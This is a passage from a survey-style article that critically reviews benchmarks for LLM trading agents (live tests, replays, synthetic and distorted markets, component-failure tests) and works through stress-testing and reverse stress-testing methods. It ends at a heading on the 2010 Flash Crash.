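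Researchers can run a replay several times, though, and test next year's model on the same days, whereas a live test happens only once. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) calls this a "reproducibility crisis", made worse because an LLM can trade very differently from one run to the next. Moving a replay to later dates keeps its data out of newer models' training data, but old and new models then trade in different markets unless researchers rerun the old ones on the new dates.

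### StockBench: four months of Dow Jones shares

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, on the 82 trading days from 3 March to 30 June 2025. In each of three runs, a model started with $100,000 in cash and could trade 20 large Dow Jones stocks once a day. The baseline, which put equal amounts of money into all 20 stocks and held them, returned 0.4%, with a maximum drawdown of 15.2%.

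The models' average returns ranged from −2.8% to 2.5%. Eight of the 13 beat the buy-and-hold baseline on return, and all 13 had a smaller drawdown. These figures don't match the abstract's claim that most models struggle to outperform buying and holding.

The advantage is small in any case. An agent that held the same shares but kept a tenth of its money in cash would have had a drawdown of about 13.7%, close to most of the models' drawdowns. The test also ignored trading costs. An agent that replaced its whole portfolio once a week, at a cost of 0.1% each time, would have lost about 1.6 percentage points over the period, which is most of the leading models' margin.

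Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' results in a falling market, from January to April 2025, and a rising one, from May to August. Every agent trailed the baseline in the first period and beat it in the second. GPT-OSS-120B moved from last place to first, so the ranking from either period would have poorly predicted the ranking in the other.

The pattern is surprising, because an agent that holds some cash should lose less than the market when it falls and gain less when it rises. In masked runs, all six of Wang's newer models behaved that way, losing less on average than the index in 2022 and trailing it in 2026, when it rose. StockBench is therefore weak evidence that agents generally do poorly in falling markets.

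### AI-Trader: three markets in six weeks

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-TRADER*, gave six models less help. The agents received prices and their current holdings, and had to search for news themselves. The models were DeepSeek-V3.1, MiniMax-M2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They traded Nasdaq-100 shares every hour and 50 large Shanghai shares every day from 1 October to 7 November 2025, and ten cryptocurrencies every day from 1 to 14 November. The main measure was total return:

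| Market | Passive baseline | Range of the six models | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | +1.87% | −0.06% to +9.56% | 3 |
| Chinese shares | +1.65% | −3.86% to +1.31% | 0 |
| Cryptocurrencies | −14.30% | −18.63% to −12.18% | 1 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only model to beat the cryptocurrency index, which it did by holding up to 41% of its money in cash while the market fell. The paper also credits it for its response on 10 October, when the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. After finding a post by President Trump about tariffs, the agent cut its technology shares from about 99% of the portfolio to 70%. Yet its maximum drawdown over the whole US test was 8.6%, compared with 3.9% for the index fund. All six models had deeper drawdowns than the baseline in both share markets, the opposite of StockBench's result.

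Fan and colleagues conclude that agents earn excess returns more easily in liquid markets like the US than in policy-driven markets like China's. Five weeks of data cannot establish this, and the agents traded hourly in one market and daily in the other, which makes the results hard to compare. The results table gives one figure per model and market, with no measure of how much results would vary across repeated runs.

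The paper describes the test as live, but the test's tools return only information dated up to "the current simulated time". A live test would not need that filter, so some of the results may come from replays of past market data.

### Agent Market Arena: does the framework matter more than the model?

StockBench and AI-Trader each tested different models in a single agent framework, the software that supplies information, divides the work and turns answers into orders. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, varied both the model and the framework. Their Agent Market Arena ran four frameworks with each of five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the 20 combinations made one decision a day on each of two shares and two cryptocurrencies from 1 August to 30 September 2025. In the scoring formula, "sell" is a bet that the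 price will fall, and "hold" earns nothing.

Qian and colleagues conclude that agents "consistently outperform" buying and holding, and that the framework affects results more than the model does. The table below checks both claims against the returns they published. The last two columns show the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst average return across frameworks and then across models. Both columns exclude the HedgeFundAgent framework, for a reason explained below.

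| Asset | Buy and hold | Combinations that beat it | Gap between frameworks | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | 0 of 20 | 31.6 | 17.7 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 16 of 20 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | 2 of 20 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Ether | +18.6% | 5 of 20 | 12.0 | 6.5 |

The first claim is wrong if it refers to returns. Only 23 of the 80 results beat buying and holding, and 16 of those were on BioMarin, the one asset that fell. An agent that made no trades would also have beaten buying and holding there.

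The second claim depends heavily on HedgeFundAgent, which combines the advice of agents that imitate famous investors. Its returns on every asset were identical to two decimal places whichever of the five models it used, including a 29.15% loss on Tesla and a 39.66% gain on ether. Qian and colleagues credit its hierarchy of agents with reducing the influence of individual models. But identical returns suggest that the model had no influence, or that the software recorded one run five times.

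With HedgeFundAgent included, the gap between frameworks is larger than the gap between models on all four assets. Without it, the gap between frameworks is larger on two assets and the gap between models is larger on the other two. The choice of model could also matter a lot within a single framework. TradeAgent, which divides the work among specialist roles, lost 38.7% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 but gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are single runs over two months, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

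The other tests also suggest that both the model and the framework matter. In AI-Trader, models using the same framework finished up to 9.6 percentage points apart on US shares. Wang found that adding one instruction, to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky, lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and its maximum drawdown by 9.4. Developers therefore need to test the exact combination of model and framework that will trade, because neither one's record is a reliable guide on its own.

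### Newer models and real money

In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran five models (Qwen3-Max, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) in simulated accounts from 13 April to 13 May 2026. The agents could trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares every four hours. The researchers also changed the framework, for example by adding a memory that lasted between decisions. In that month, adding memory raised Grok 4.20's return by 2.9 percentage points and lowered Qwen3-Max's by 6.5, compared with the same models without it.

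Rankings by return were unstable. Over the 30 days, the order of two models reversed 19 to 29 times, depending on the framework. Rankings based on how the agents worked, such as how well they used tools or followed rules, reversed only zero to eight times.

Those measures can also reveal problems that don't show up in returns. In the runs with explicit trading rules, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both returned about 5.7%, but they scored 0.63 and 0.85 out of 1 for complying with the rules, which a program checked directly from their decisions. Compliance may be the most useful thing a short live test can measure when testing robustness, since an agent can break a rule many times in a month without yet losing money.

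*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two groups of agents. In the first, Qwen3-235B traded cryptocurrency with real money in 3,505 user-funded accounts for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second group traded from June to August, mostly in simulated accounts. Neither group showed skill at predicting price direction, and the second lost money and did worse than a matched benchmark of retail traders. The number of accounts makes this good evidence about how such agents behave, but the first group used one model in one market for three weeks, so its results amount to far fewer than 3,505 independent tests of skill.

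The University of Hong Kong extended this kind of testing to foreign exchange. On 14 July 2026, HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) announced the results of Agentic Trader, a contest that tested leading LLMs as independent currency traders. A passive baseline is harder to choose for currencies than for shares, because buying one currency means selling another and there is no obvious market portfolio.

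### The chance that a live test contains a crisis

A four-month test on live markets has about a 4% chance of including the start of a severe crisis, assuming such crises begin at a constant rate averaging one every eight years. The true rate depends on what counts as severe. At the assumed rate, the chance that at least one crisis begins during a test of t years is 1 − e^(−t/8), where t is 1/3 for a four-month test.

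| Length of test | Chance that a severe crisis begins |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 2% |
| 4 months | 4% |
| 1 year | 12% |
| 5 years | 46% |

If crises began once every four years instead, a four-month test would still have only an 8% chance of catching the start of one. Testing more models at the same time does not raise this chance, because they all trade on the same days. A test that does catch the start of a crisis may also end before the recovery, so it would not show whether the agent bought back too late.

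The calculation applies to tests whose dates researchers set in advance. In a replay, they can choose a period they already know was turbulent, as Chen and colleagues did with the spring of 2025. A replay is therefore more practical for testing a new model on a recent shock, as long as the shock came after the model's training cutoff.

### One market path and simulated trades

Every agent in a live test faces the same sequence of prices, so the test cannot show how an agent would have done if the market had moved differently. Results also depend on the choice of assets. In StockBench, Kimi K2 lost 4.6% on average with a list of five shares and gained 3.2% with a list of ten. GPT-OSS-120B's return rose by a similar amount, so the difference probably came from the shares and not the agents.

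A short test also contains few independent decisions. Agent Market Arena's agents made about 42 decisions on each share, and holding a position for two weeks is closer to one independent decision than to ten. Trading every four hours, as in LiveMACE, gives about 180 decisions in a month, but they all depend on the same month of news and prices. Qian and colleagues highlight a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla, compared with 6.00 for buying and holding. A Sharpe ratio measured over two months has such a large error that this difference is almost no evidence of better trading.

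*LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test on shares and prediction markets, found that strong results in one market did not carry over to the other. The agents' skills may be specific to a market, but the same pattern would appear if the good results were mostly luck.

Simulated trades make trading look easier than it is. StockBench omits costs, slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price a trader gets) and limits on how much an agent can buy or sell. According to AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets*, Agent Market Arena also ignores transaction costs. These omissions matter most in a crisis, when buyers withdraw and an agent may have to sell far below the last quoted price. A live test with real money avoids this problem, but if its orders are small, it provides little evidence about how large ones would fare.

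The agent can change during a long test. A provider may update or withdraw a commercial model, and researchers fix faults in their own software. The effect of these changes can be hard to detect. Wang reran earlier tests with the same model, period and seed after small changes to the code, and total returns differed by 5.4 percentage points on average. Runs with different seeds differed by 5.2 points, so Wang could not separate the effect of the code changes from ordinary randomness.

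### Can rolling tests solve the problem?

Qian and colleagues plan to keep Agent Market Arena running, and Chen and colleagues plan to add new periods to StockBench. Over enough years, such tests would cover rising markets, falling markets and eventually a crisis, and the agents could not have memorised the outcomes. The tests would also record decisions made before anyone knew the outcome, which no backtest can do.

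Rolling tests are a good way to make up for the shortness of any single test, but they are slow. At the assumed rate of one severe crisis every eight years, a rolling test would need to run for about five and a half years to have an even chance of including the start of one. Few commercial models stay in use that long, so one model would trade through the calm years and a later one through the crisis.

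Researchers could avoid this by running the same agent for years on an open-weight model, since they can store a copy that no provider can change or withdraw. But by the time a crisis arrived, most people would probably be using newer models. Those models would have no record of trading live through the crisis, and if their training data included it, a replay would no longer test them on unseen conditions.

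## How can an agent be tested on conditions that never occurred?

Developers can create market conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. They can change a rule of the market after training, generate prices and news for events that never happened, distort real data, or make one part of the agent fail. They can repeat an invented crisis as often as necessary, changing one detail at a time, which is impossible in a live market. It is difficult to show that an agent's behaviour in an invented crisis is evidence of how it would behave in a real one.

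### Changing the market after training

A developer can train an agent in a simulated market, freeze it, change one market parameter, such as a fee, and measure how the agent's results change. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) does this in a simulated market where households with solar panels sell surplus electricity to their neighbours. Buyers and sellers each name a price once a day, and an auction matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. Anyone left unmatched trades with the grid, which initially pays sellers 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and charges buyers 20 cents, so any price between the two suits both sides.

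The study compared three bidding strategies. The first picked random prices between the two grid tariffs. The second, an ε-greedy algorithm, recorded the average reward from each price it had tried, usually chose the price with the highest average, and occasionally tried another at random. The third was an LLM, GPT-5-mini, which received the two tariffs and the results of its last ten bids.

The researchers then raised both tariffs by 7 cents, to 17 and 27, and allowed no further learning. Before the change, the ε-greedy algorithm had done about as well as the LLM. Afterwards it made far fewer trades and did worse than random bidding, while the LLM's results hardly changed. In a market made up only of ε-greedy traders, the price had settled at about 16.5 cents. A buyer who still bids that amount will find no seller, because the grid now pays 17.

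This is evidence in the LLM's favour, since it used new information immediately, without retraining. But the market was small, with ten buyers and ten sellers in the main experiments, and the LLM's prompt stated the new tariffs. The random bidder also drew its prices from the new range. Only the ε-greedy algorithm was tied to old prices in cents. If its designer had stored each price as a position between the two tariffs, 16.5 cents would have been 65% of the way up, and the same learned rule would have bid 23.5 cents after the change. The experiment may therefore show the value of knowing the tariffs more than that of reasoning. A harder test would change something the prompt leaves out, such as the number of buyers.

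The ε-greedy algorithm needed about 40 daily rounds to learn its first prices, so it might have recovered about as quickly if it had been free to learn. Lotfi and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether reinforcement learning has the same weakness.

A tester can also compare the frozen agent with one retrained under the new conditions. Suppose a trading policy earns 8% a year when trading costs 0.1% and 2% when it costs 0.5%, while a policy retrained at the higher cost earns 5%. Three points of the six-point fall come from the higher cost itself, and the other three come from the frozen policy's failure to adapt.

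### Stylised facts as a test of realism

Changing a fee leaves the rest of the market as it was. To create a whole new market, a developer needs a generator of prices, and some way to tell whether those prices are realistic. Researchers usually check for stylised facts, which are statistical patterns that recur across many assets, countries and periods. Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *TradeFM*, list three of them:

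- **Fat tails.** Extreme returns are far more common than under a normal distribution.
- **Clustered volatility.** Large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction.
- **Little autocorrelation in returns.** Beyond very short intervals, one return says almost nothing about the direction of the next.

Kurtosis measures fat tails. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. If 49 of 100 returns are +1%, 49 are −1%, one is +10% and one is −10%, the kurtosis is about 23. To detect clustering, researchers ignore the signs of the returns and check whether their sizes are correlated from one period to the next.

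A generator needs to reproduce both the kurtosis and the volatility clustering of real returns. Shuffling a year of real returns into random order preserves the kurtosis but destroys the clustering. An agent that sensibly sells some of its holdings after a volatile day would gain nothing from its caution in the shuffled market, because the next day would be no riskier than any other.

The simplest generators draw returns from a formula. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) tests an agent in 120 synthetic markets, some with normally distributed returns and others with fat tails, sudden jumps or both. The agent with risk controls returned 15.3 percentage points more than buying and holding, with a 95% interval from 12.2 to 18.4. That interval applies only to markets generated by the chosen formulas. Generating ten times as many markets would narrow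 it without making it more accurate for a real market. The designer also chooses whether prices tend to rise, which largely determines how well buying and holding does.

Comparing two versions of the agent in the same markets is more useful. Risk controls lowered returns by 4.5 percentage points on average, but they also reduced drawdowns and prevented about 38 rejected orders per market.

### M3: generating a market order by order

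*M3* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more detailed generator. Exchanges keep an order book, a list of the buy and sell orders waiting at each price. M3 generates the next order from the current state of the book, much as an LLM generates the next word. A program that follows the exchange's matching rules then executes the order and updates the book, and M3 generates another. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 31.9 billion orders and cancellations for 800 Chinese shares from January 2024 to November 2025, and tested it on data from December 2025.

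M3 matched the kurtosis of real 60-second returns more closely than two older methods did. One is a zero-intelligence model, which places orders at random, and the other is a Hawkes process, in which each order makes further orders more likely. Real returns had a kurtosis of 20.1, compared with 29.6 for M3, 49.2 for the Hawkes process and 54.9 for the zero-intelligence model. M3 also reproduced clustered volatility and the lack of autocorrelation in returns.

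Another check was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, where 0 means they are identical:

| Interval | Zero intelligence | Hawkes process | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| 30 seconds | 0.173 | 0.172 | 0.155 |
| 60 seconds | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.207 |
| 120 seconds | 0.287 | 0.297 | 0.364 |

The paper claims that M3 matches real data most closely on this measure, but at 120 seconds it was the worst of the three. On a second measure, the Wasserstein distance, it was the best at every interval. M3's advantage is therefore already doubtful at two minutes, and testing a trading agent that decides once a day requires a market that stays realistic for weeks.

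A generator for stress tests must also respond realistically to new orders. In real markets, the price impact of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. When Zhang and colleagues added large orders to M3's market, impact grew in proportion to order size raised to the power of 0.53 for purchases and 0.52 for sales, close to the 0.5 of a square root. But those orders were meant to make up at most 1% of trading, so the result does not show what happens when everyone tries to sell at once.

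M3 does not include news, and it generates orders for a single stock without modelling links to other assets. It could test an agent that splits a large sale into small orders, but not one that reads headlines or relies on bonds to offset falling stocks.

### Invented news for an invented half-year

Emmanoulopoulos, Olby and colleagues (2025), in *To Trade or Not to Trade*, used a commercial simulator, Simudyne Horizon, to generate an alternative path for the S&P 500 from January to July 2023. LLMs then wrote news to match the price changes, mixing real events with fictional ones such as a major cyberattack on financial infrastructure and the blocking of a pharmaceutical merger. Several of the researchers work for Simudyne, and another works for Barclays.

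In the simulated half-year, a $1,000 investment in the index lost $99. The real index rose strongly over those months, so relying on memory of 2023 would have misled a model. Masking cannot contradict a model's memory in this way, because it leaves the real outcome unchanged.

Seven LLMs traded the index using news alone, and then again with risk estimates from a statistical model that the LLM itself had built:

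| Model | Profit, news only | Profit, news and risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | −$12 | +$53 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | −$22 | +$45 |
| o1-mini | −$13 | −$66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −$62 | −$88 |
| o3-mini | −$113 | −$55 |
| Buy and hold | −$99 | −$99 |

GPT-4o-mini improved from a $71 loss to roughly breaking even. Llama 3.3 lost $28 with news alone and failed to build a working risk model.

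Using news alone, six of the seven models lost less than the index, perhaps only because they held some cash. Emmanoulopoulos and colleagues report that adding the risk estimates raised the average Sharpe ratio by 22%, but this figure is hard to interpret because most of the ratios were negative. Among the six models that completed both tests, the average rose from −0.94 to −0.54, although two models' ratios fell. The tests covered only one half-year, so this is weak evidence that the estimates helped.

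The test also used only one synthetic path, though the main advantage of a simulator is that it can generate many. With 200 paths, the researchers could have reported how often each agent lost more than 10%.

In a real market, many large price moves have no clear cause, and much news has no effect on prices. A generator of synthetic markets should therefore include unexplained moves and irrelevant news. If every fall came with a suitable story, the news would be more informative than it is in practice, and the test would overstate how well an agent that reads the news would perform in a real market.

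### TraderBench: distorting prices in four levels

It is cheaper to start with real prices and distort them. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, did this with historical cryptocurrency prices at four levels:

1. **Baseline:** the original prices.
2. **Noisy:** random price errors with a standard deviation of 2%, and occasional jumps in trading volume to three times the normal level.
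3. **Meta:** noise combined with altered trends and false breakouts, in which a price briefly leaves its usual range.
4. **Adversarial:** false signals aimed at common trading rules, such as those based on moving averages.

Each level has a score out of 100, based on total return (35%), the Sharpe ratio (30%), the share of winning trades (20%) and maximum drawdown (15%). The 12 models scored as follows:

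| Model | Baseline | Noisy | Meta | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Seven others | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |

The seven others were Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7-Flash, two GPT-OSS models and three Qwen3 models. Their scores were nearly constant, so Yuan and colleagues infer that they followed a fixed strategy, probably trading very little or buying and holding. If so, their results were robust only because the agents ignored the market. Developers should report an agent's robustness score together with how much it traded, since an agent that never trades would pass almost any test of this kind.

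The levels are meant to become harder, but seven of the 12 models scored higher on the adversarial data than on the original prices. Gemma3-27B lost 28 points at the noisy level and recovered most of them at the next two. Each model ran only once, on six cryptocurrency tasks, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The false signals may also have been too weak to mislead an LLM, or may have happened to favour some strategies.

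Random price errors are also a poor imitation of a turbulent market. If a price is 2% too high in one period and the next error is independent, the price will tend to fall back. An agent that buys after every dip could profit from this pattern if its orders were filled at the distorted prices. If they were filled at the original prices, the test would measure how well the agent copes with faulty data. Responses to turbulence and to faulty data are both worth testing, but the agent should behave differently in each case.

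TraderBench also tests options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. It gives equal weight to four scores:

| Part of the options score | What it covers | Range across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Profit and loss | Largest gain, largest loss and break-even price | 80–93 |
| Strategy | Choice of contracts and the reasons given | 65–75 |
| Risk management | Position size and hedging | 48–72 |
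| The Greeks | How the option's value responds to changes, within 5% of the correct figure | 18–53 |

Delta, the best known of the Greeks, is the change in an option's value when the underlying share rises by $1. Suppose an agent holds options to buy 10,000 shares, and each option has a delta of 0.5. It should sell 5,000 shares short to offset small price movements. If it miscalculates delta as 0.3, it will sell only 3,000. When the share falls by $5, the options lose about $25,000 and the short position gains $15,000, so the agent loses about $10,000 even though it had calculated that the position was hedged.

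The models had access to a pricing tool but still did badly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models may have given the tool wrong inputs or misread its output. Such errors matter in unfamiliar conditions such as a crisis, when volatility changes quickly and an agent must recalculate its hedge with new inputs.

Part of the options score depends on an LLM judge. When three different judges scored the same GPT-5.2 answers, the options score varied by 6.4 points and the cryptocurrency score by only 0.3. A difference of a few points between two models on options is therefore not meaningful.

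### TradeTrap: disturbing one part of the agent

An agent can also fail in an ordinary market because one of its parts goes wrong. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) divide a trading agent into four components: market intelligence, which collects prices and news; strategy formulation, where the LLM plans; portfolio and ledger handling, which records trades and holdings; and trade execution. They disturb the first three, one at a time, and compare each run with an undisturbed one.

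They tested two types of agent. In an adaptive agent, the LLM decides which tools to use and when. A procedural agent follows a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. Both started with $5,000 and traded Nasdaq-100 shares over October 2025, without trading costs. In each cell below, the first figure comes from the undisturbed run:

| What was disturbed | Agent | Return | Maximum drawdown | Largest single holding |
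|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Adaptive | 11.6% → 5.3% | 4.7% → 4.9% | 80% → 77% |
| Instructions for planning | Adaptive | 7.8% → 0.9% | 2.3% → 8.1% | 39% → 100% |
| Instructions for planning | Procedural | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.6% → 1.8% | 19% → 16% |
| Stored trade history | Adaptive | 7.8% → 1.9% | 2.3% → 3.4% | 39% → 43% |
| Stored trade history | Procedural | 1.0% → −0.2% | 1.5% → 1.7% | 16% → 15% |
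| Reported holdings | Adaptive | 7.8% → 9.8% | 2.3% → 3.1% | 39% → 63% |
| Reported holdings | Procedural | 0.9% → −61.0% | 1.6% → 92.0% | 19% → 100% |

The worst result came from a simple record-keeping error. The records repeatedly showed that the procedural agent still held shares it had already sold, so it kept selling and built up a short position while prices were rising. Its positions averaged more than six times its capital. The LLM may have reasoned correctly at every step given this information.

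The same component misled the adaptive agent in the other direction. The agent's records wrongly showed that it held none of a certain share, so it kept buying more. Its return went up because the share price rose, so a test that measured only returns would have counted this as an improvement. The failure is clearer from the size of the holding than from the return.

The adaptive agent's largest holding was 39% of the portfolio without news, 80% with genuine news and 77% with false news, so its high concentration did not result from the news being false. Yan and colleagues also conclude that the procedural agent's fixed sequence partly protects it from false news, but they report no run of that agent with genuine news in that experiment. All the results cover a single month in which the market rose, so small differences between runs may be due to chance.

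Software outside the LLM could have prevented the two failures caused by wrong holdings. Before each order, it could compare the agent's records with the broker's and reject any order that would take a position above, say, 25% of the portfolio. Published designs rarely include such checks. Wang and Saxena found that none of the seven designs with released code enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the LLM.

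### A scenario from start to finish

These methods can be combined in a single test. The following example is hypothetical, and its figures are illustrative. An agent manages $100 million, with $60 million in a stock fund, $30 million in a bond fund and $10 million in cash. The two funds usually have a correlation of −0.3. The test has three elements:

- **A price gap.** After a weekend, stocks open 12% lower and bonds 4% lower, with no trades at the prices in between.
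- **Vanished liquidity.** Every $5 million sold within an hour lowers that fund's price by a further 1%. New buyers arrive an hour later.
- **A reversed correlation.** Stocks and bonds now move together, with a correlation of +0.6.

The gap alone costs the agent $8.4 million, whatever it does on Monday. A stop-loss order at 5% below Friday's price would not reduce that loss, because the first available price is already 12% below Friday's.

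The developer runs two versions of what happens after the opening. In one, stocks fall another 10% by Friday and bonds another 3%. In the other, stocks recover by 8% and bonds by 2%. Running only the first would favour an agent that always sells everything.

The expected safe behaviour is to check the price against a second source, stop buying, alert a person, and sell some stock in small orders. The developer writes down the pass criteria before the first run:

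1. The total loss is at most $13 million if the fall continues and at most $8 million if prices recover.
2. The agent sells no more than $5 million of either fund in any hour.
3. It buys nothing until a person approves.
4. The alert goes out within ten seconds of the opening.
5. The agent meets all these conditions in each of 20 runs of both versions.

Four possible responses would produce these total losses:

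| Response on Monday | Fall continues | Prices recover |
|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | $14.5 million | $3.6 million |
| Sell everything in the first hour | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Move $20 million from stocks to bonds over four hours | $13.2 million | $4.9 million |
| Sell $20 million of stocks over four hours and keep the cash | $12.6 million | $5.3 million |

Only the last response passes. Selling everything at once keeps the loss below $13 million if the fall continues, but it costs $3.6 million in poor prices and misses the recovery.

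Moving money into bonds would have been reasonable under the old correlation. Suppose daily volatility is now 4% for stocks and 2% for bonds. With a correlation of −0.3, the agent would calculate that the move cuts the portfolio's daily volatility from $2.0 million to $1.4 million. With the true correlation of +0.6, volatility after the move is $2.1 million; it would have been $1.7 million if the agent had kept the cash.

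If an agent fails, the developer can find which of the three elements caused the failure by switching each one on or off and comparing the results across all eight combinations, including the ordinary market. The developer should also run a version in which the 12% fall is a data error and the second source still shows Friday's price. An agent that sells in that version has failed, even if it passed all the others.

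Twenty runs are necessary because an LLM can respond differently to the same input. By the formula used earlier for crises, an agent that passes all 20 independent runs could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

Setting the criteria in advance prevents the developer from adjusting them to suit the result. If the developer had seen the third response before setting the criteria, a loss of $13.2 million might have seemed close enough to $13 million.

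### Reverse stress testing

In an ordinary stress test, such as the ones regulators require of banks, someone chooses the conditions and calculates the loss. Reverse stress testing starts with an unacceptable loss and searches for conditions that would cause it. It can therefore reveal a weakness that nobody thought to test for.

For a fixed portfolio there is an exact solution. Let w be the list of portfolio weights and x the list of returns, with an average of zero and covariance matrix Σ. Many combinations of returns would produce a loss of L. The most plausible one, in the sense of having the smallest Mahalanobis distance, is

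x = −L Σw / (wᵀΣw).

The portfolio above has weights of 0.6 in stocks and 0.3 in bonds, with usual daily volatilities of 1% and 0.5% and a correlation of −0.3. In the most plausible scenario for a 10% loss in one day, stocks fall 16.9% and bonds rise 0.5%. If the correlation is +0.6, the most plausible 10% loss occurs when stocks fall 14.1% and bonds fall 5.2%. A search based only on the historical covariance would miss the second scenario, so the search must vary the correlation as well as the returns.

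No such formula exists for a trading agent, because its holdings depend on its decisions. The developer has to search by simulation:

1. Define the failure, such as a 15% loss or a breach of a position limit.
2. Set bounds on the conditions, for example on the size of a gap and on how long liquidity stays low.
3. Run the agent in a varied sample of conditions within those bounds.
4. Make small changes to the conditions that came closest to failure, and run the agent again.
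5. Repeat until the agent fails, and then look for the mildest conditions that still make it fail.
6. Ask people who know the market whether those conditions could occur.

The last step is essential because a search will also exploit errors in the simulator. If simulated prices can fall forever without attracting a buyer, the search will probably find that case first.

Searching with an LLM agent is slow. TradingAgents needs 240 seconds per decision, so testing it on 10,000 sets of conditions with five decisions each would take about 139 days if the tests ran one after another. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) describes a compromise for testing stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a fixed value. LLM agents look for new ways to attack the currency, and much faster programs that imitate the agents' behaviour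 run the large-scale tests. These programs might miss a failure that depends on how the LLM interprets a particular piece of news.

### Can a generator produce more than the past?

The main objection to synthetic markets is that a generator fitted to past data may only reproduce the past. Its design can make this worse. Before training M3, Zhang and colleagues clipped order prices, volumes and waiting times at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, so the model was never trained on the true size of the most extreme values. TradeFM, a generator developed at JPMorgan, puts the most extreme values into catch-all categories, which removes the difference between an unusual order and an unprecedented one.

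China, M3's training market, also restricts daily price moves to 10%, as Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues note, so the 12% gap in the scenario above could not appear in the training data for shares under that rule.

Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues reply that a model which reproduces the stylised facts has learned the lasting structure of markets and has not merely memorised history, but a recording of last year's prices would also reproduce that year's stylised facts. For better evidence, they trained TradeFM on US shares from 2024 and tested it on January to September 2025, when volatility was higher. Its output stayed about equally close to real data throughout those nine months. Its predictions for Chinese and Japanese shares were only moderately worse than for US shares, although those markets have different trading rules. So a generator can work for months and countries outside its training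 data. But these checks average over large numbers of mostly ordinary orders, and a model could pass them while doing badly in the few minutes of a crash. The paper lists stress testing as a use that still needs validation.

Users can also steer a generator away from the past. *FlowLOB* (2026) notes that traditional simulators, in which simple programmed traders interact, are easy to steer but reproduce only some of the stylised facts. *DiffLOB* (2026) tries to combine control with realism. The user chooses the future trend, volatility, liquidity and balance of buy and sell orders, and the model generates an order book to match. Adding these generated examples to real data improved other models' predictions in extreme conditions. This is good evidence that a generator can produce useful new combinations of familiar conditions. It is less convincing evidence that a generator can handle values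 far outside the training range, because there is no real order book to compare with the result.

LLMs can also write the scenarios. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) argues that conventional methods poorly handle pandemics, energy shocks and other rare events that fall outside their data, and uses LLMs to write economic scenarios for individual countries. An LLM's training data describes many events that never affected a given market, and some that never happened at all. But that data still comes from the past, and if the same model writes the scenario and trades in it, the events may be more predictable to the agent than real ones would be. A developer can reduce this risk by having a different model or a person write the scenario.

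The objection's importance depends on the purpose of the test. A developer can test whether an agent's software handles negative prices by putting one in a price feed, without using a generator. Similarly crude conditions are enough to test position limits, data checks and alerts.

How much an agent would lose depends on how other traders respond and how quickly buyers return. For an unprecedented event, a generator's estimate of that loss can't be checked until the event happens. A developer can still run the agent under several assumptions about both. If the agent stays within its limits only when buyers return within an hour, that is a reason to give it less money to manage.

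## What happens when many agents meet the same shock?

When many agents react to a shock in the same way, their orders can turn a small fall in price into a crash. Testing one agent on recorded prices cannot show this, because those prices don't respond to the agent's orders. In one simulation, a few hundred LLM agents were enough to crash a thinly traded stock unless trading halts and loss limits outside the model were in place. It is less certain that agents would act alike in a real market, and this seems to depend on what they are reacting to.

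Suppose a recorded price falls from $100 to $98 and then recovers. An agent that sells 300 shares at $98 ends up $600 worse off than if it had held them. If a developer runs 400 copies of the agent on the same recording, each copy loses $600, as though buyers had been willing to take all 120,000 shares at $98. In a real market, the later copies would have sold at lower prices, and those prices might have led other agents to sell too.

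### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

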